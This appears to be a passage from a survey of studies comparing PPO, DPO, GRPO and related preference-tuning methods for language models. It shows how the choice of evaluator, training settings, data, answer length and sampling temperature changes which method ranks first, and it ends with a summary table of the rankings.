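A public OpenAssistant reward model scored VCB above DPO on 58.7% of HH-RLHF prompts and above PPO on 77.8%. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, these figures imply that DPO would beat PPO about 71% of the time. The same calculation gives about 74% for TL;DR. DPO also came closest to VCB when GPT-4 was the judge.

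The choice between a reward model and GPT-4 doesn't explain why Mao and colleagues disagree with Xu and colleagues, because the two measures agreed within each study, favoring PPO in one and DPO in the other. The studies used different base models and PPO implementations, and they used "DPO" for different procedures. Mao and colleagues trained DPO on new answers that the SFT model generated and a reward model ranked, which is closer to one round of iterative DPO than to the plain DPO of Xu and colleagues.

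The evaluator did matter to the size of VCB's lead over DPO. The table gives wins minus losses in percentage points:

| Evaluator | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | 17.4 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4 | 6.5 | 20.9 |
| People | 7.0 | 17.0 |

VCB's lead was larger on HH-RLHF than on TL;DR when measured by the reward model, but larger on TL;DR when judged by GPT-4 or by people. The human ratings come from two PhD students and a sample of 100 prompts, so they only modestly support GPT-4's result.

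Mao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the reward models' higher accuracy on TL;DR. Better training rewards could explain why VCB really did improve more on TL;DR, but not why its lead there was smaller under the public reward model. That model's accuracy was similar on the two datasets (69.3% on HH-RLHF and 71.5% on TL;DR), so random errors would have shrunk both leads by similar amounts. A bias shared by the training and public reward models is a more likely cause, because both started from DeBERTa and were trained on the same two datasets.

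### PPO and DPO on eleven benchmarks

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the methods more broadly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open model, using each method on each of five preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained the PPO reward model on the same labeled pairs as the DPO model. They tested all ten resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

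| Category | How the benchmarks are scored | PPO's average lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Correct multiple-choice answers | −0.1 |
| Reasoning | Correct final answers | +1.3 |
| Coding | Program tests | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | Classifiers built from GPT models | −2.5 |
| Safety | GPT-4 for refusals, a small classifier for toxic text | +2.3 |
| Instruction following | GPT-4 judges for AlpacaEval 1 and 2, automatic checks for IFEval | +0.1 |
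| **Average** | | **+0.7** |

The average difference is statistically significant, but PPO is not better at everything. Its coding lead is the most convincing, because it appears on all five datasets and is measured with program tests. Its safety lead comes from a single dataset, an early collection of Chatbot Arena votes, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods were about equally safe.

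PPO had a small average lead in instruction following, but which method did better depended on the benchmark. PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1. Since its average lead across the category was only 0.1, PPO must have trailed DPO by roughly 3 points or more on IFEval, which uses a program to check instructions such as "write in more than 400 words".

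The choice of measure also affects which PPO model looks best. Ivison and colleagues continued one PPO run for three passes through its prompts. Its AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but its IFEval score peaked after half a pass and its score on school mathematics problems peaked after one pass. Loosening the KL penalty also raised AlpacaEval 2 scores but lowered overall performance. Ivison and colleagues suggest this was because their reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing more strongly for their scores made the answers more appealing to a GPT-4 judge.

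### PPO settings that change the winner

In the APPS experiments of Xu and colleagues, a basic version of PPO solved only 18.0% of introductory problems, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO and 38.6% for the SFT model. Xu and colleagues then made three changes:

| PPO version (Code Llama 34B) | Introductory problems solved |
|---|---|
| Basic, with 64 answers per batch | 18.0% |
| Plus rescaling of the learning signal within each batch | 38.1% |
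| Plus larger batches | 42.3% |
| Plus a reference model that slowly follows the tuned one | 44.4% |

Iterative DPO beat the basic version of PPO by 16 points but lost to the final version by 10. The tests were the same throughout, so PPO's training settings alone reversed the ranking.

On dialogue, the same three changes raised PPO's held-out reward score only slightly, from 0.706 to 0.718. Doubling the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 had a larger effect, lowering PPO's score to 0.629, just above DPO's 0.611.

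DPO can also suffer from poor settings. Xu and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for DPO on HH-RLHF. Ivison and colleagues found that 0.01 worked best in pilot experiments with a larger model. Xu and colleagues may therefore have missed a better setting, though the best value depends on the model and data.

Speeding up training can affect benchmark scores almost as much as the choice of method. Ivison and colleagues cut PPO's training time from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers in larger batches, but this lowered the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1, a loss almost as large as PPO's average lead over DPO.

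### Data that matter more than the method

In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across five datasets, and PPO's ranged from 55.9 to 62.2. Changing the dataset moved each method's average by up to 6.3 points, nine times the difference between the methods. DPO trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of answers rated by GPT-4, scored higher than PPO trained on any of the other four datasets.

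PPO's results also depend on its training prompts. When Ivison and colleagues tuned a Llama 3 8B model, PPO averaged 65.8 and DPO averaged 64.1. Replacing some of PPO's prompts with additional mathematics and coding prompts lowered its average to 58.9, below DPO's.

In the SafeRLHF experiments, Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both answers were unsafe, then also removed those in which both were safe. Their main table compares DPO trained on this reduced data with PPO trained on all the pairs. A separate table shows both methods on each version of the data:

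| Training pairs | PPO helpfulness | DPO helpfulness | PPO safe answers | DPO safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | +1.69 | −1.62 | 99.5% | 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | +5.88 | +2.46 | 92.6% | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | −8.04 | −2.86 | 94.9% | 95.8% |

On the most heavily filtered data, DPO did better on both measures. Each remaining pair contained one safe and one unsafe answer, so PPO's reward model learned only about safety, and the PPO model often refused to answer. The DPO runs had the advantage of extra fine-tuning on safe answers, which at least the first PPO run lacked, so even this comparison is not fully controlled. It still shows that changing the data can reverse a ranking under the same evaluator.

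The ranking of DPO variants also varies by dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* reports GPT-4 win rates against the SFT model for DPO, IPO and rDPO (a version designed for noisy labels), all trained on the datasets' original labels. On HH-RLHF, rDPO ranked first with 46.4%. On TL;DR, IPO ranked first with 59.5% and DPO last with 55.7%. On UltraFeedback, IPO ranked first and rDPO last. Some of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

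### Answer length and sampling temperature

Correcting for length can change the order of closely matched methods. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) compares its own method, CPO, with DPO and several variants, all tuned from Llama 3 8B. CPO ranks first on AlpacaEval 2 with or without length control. DPO is second by raw win rate, but after length control second place goes to SimPO, which scores answers by their average probability per token. CPO leads the runner-up by only 0.55 points before length control and 0.66 after. With 805 instructions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

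Ivison and colleagues used the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, so longer answers probably don't account for most of PPO's 3.4-point lead there. The GPT-4 results from Gou and Nguyen and from Xu and colleagues aren't corrected for length, so longer answers may have contributed to them.

Sampling temperature can have a larger effect than either the method or the judge, as the human ratings of PPO in the original DPO paper showed. Mao and colleagues list a sampling temperature of 1, which may have contributed to PPO's poor results in their study. For a fair comparison, researchers would choose the best temperature for each method on separate prompts, or report results at several temperatures.

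### GRPO and newer judges

Karouzos and colleagues (2026) added GRPO to the comparison. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on TL;DR summaries, tuned it on TL;DR preferences, then tested it on Reddit posts and news articles. They used GPT-5-nano to compare the model's summaries with human-written ones.

| Method | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
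| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

DPO won by 27 points on Reddit posts, but DPO, PPO and GRPO were almost level on news. On Reddit posts, the PPO model did worse than the SFT model it started from, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to PPO's instability, so PPO's 46-point deficit there is poor evidence of what a well-tuned PPO model can do. GRPO, which also learns from a reward model and answers generated during training, avoided this collapse.

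Here too, data mattered more than the method. Plain SFT on news summaries written by a larger model raised the win rate on news to 83.4%, higher than any method in the table.

Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity by sampling 16 summaries of each article and calculating how much they differed in meaning. When training used the larger model's summaries, diversity was 0.25 for GRPO and 0.22 for PPO, but only 0.07 to 0.08 for DPO and similar methods that learn from fixed data. Win rates don't show this difference or the repeated template in DPO's news summaries.

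Changing only the judge's prompt reversed the ranking of two DPO models on cooking questions, though the gaps were small. Both models had learned preferences from an engineering forum, but one had also seen cooking answers during SFT. With the ordinary prompt, the model trained only on engineering answers won 61.5% of comparisons and the other won 58.8%. With a prompt that told the judge to penalize answering like an engineer, the engineering-only model won 57.6% and the other won 60.9%.

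*MaPPO* (2025) directly compares human raters with a newer GPT judge. The MaPPO method adds prior knowledge to DPO's training objective. A majority of five raters preferred its answers to ordinary DPO's on 59.4% of 1,000 prompts. GPT-4.1 chose them 52.9% of the time, with a standard error of 1.7 points, which is not significantly different from 50%.

Much of that gap may come from taking a majority vote among raters, which enlarges a lead. If each rater independently had a 55% chance of preferring the MaPPO answer, the majority would prefer it on 59% of prompts, so GPT-4.1's preference rate may differ from a single rater's by only about 2 points.

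The same training method can also give very different results from one run to the next. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compares two ways of choosing training pairs for iterative DPO. One picks pairs at random, and the other first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain. In an experiment with Gemma 2B and a DeBERTa reward model, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 14.1 across runs. Uncertainty-based selection lowered it by 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Only some of the random-selection runs collapsed, so a comparison based on a single run could have missed the difference.

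The better way to choose pairs also depended on the measure. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models tested, but the alternative preserved more benchmark accuracy.

### The rankings side by side

In this table, two percentages separated by "to" are the winner's and loser's shares, and any remainder is ties.

| Study | Task | Instrument | Winner | Margin |
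|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | TL;DR | People | DPO over PPO | 58% to 42% |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | TL;DR | GPT-4, simple prompt | PPO over DPO | 53% to 47% |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | TL;DR | GPT-4, concise prompt | DPO over PPO | 54% to 46% |
| Gou and Nguyen | HH-RLHF | Training reward model | Hybrid, then PPO, then DPO | 0.29 over PPO, 1.30 over DPO |
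| Gou and Nguyen | HH-RLHF | GPT-4 Turbo | Hybrid over PPO | 38.6% to 22.4% |
| Gou and Nguyen | HH-RLHF, helpful | People | Hybrid over PPO | 62.0% to 18.7% |
| Gou and Nguyen | HH-RLHF, harmless | People | Unclear | Hybrid ahead, 16% to 6% |
| Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Held-out reward model | PPO, then iterative DPO, then DPO | 0.04 over iterative DPO, 0.11 over DPO |
| Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF | GPT-4 | Unclear | PPO ahead of DPO, 42% to 30%, and of iterative DPO, 36% to 28% |
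| Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF | People | Unclear | PPO ahead of DPO, 45% to 29%, and of iterative DPO, 38% to 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | CodeContests | Program tests | PPO, then iterative DPO, then DPO | 22.4%, 3.2% and 0% solved |
| Mao and colleagues | HH-RLHF | Public reward model | VCB, then DPO, then PPO | VCB beats DPO 58.7% of the time and PPO 77.8% |
| Ivison and colleagues | Eleven benchmarks | Tests, classifiers and GPT judges | PPO over DPO | 0.7 points |
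| Ivison and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 judge | PPO over DPO | 3.4 points |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Reddit posts | GPT-5-nano | DPO, then GRPO, then PPO | 27 points over GRPO, 46 over PPO |
| Karouzos and colleagues | News articles | GPT-5-nano | Nearly level | PPO ahead of GRPO by 0.9 points and of DPO by 1.6 |
| *MaPPO* | General prompts | People, majority of five | MaPPO over DPO | 59.4% to 40.6% |
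| *MaPPO* | Head-to-head test | GPT-4.1 | Unclear | MaPPO ahead, 52.9% to 47.1% |
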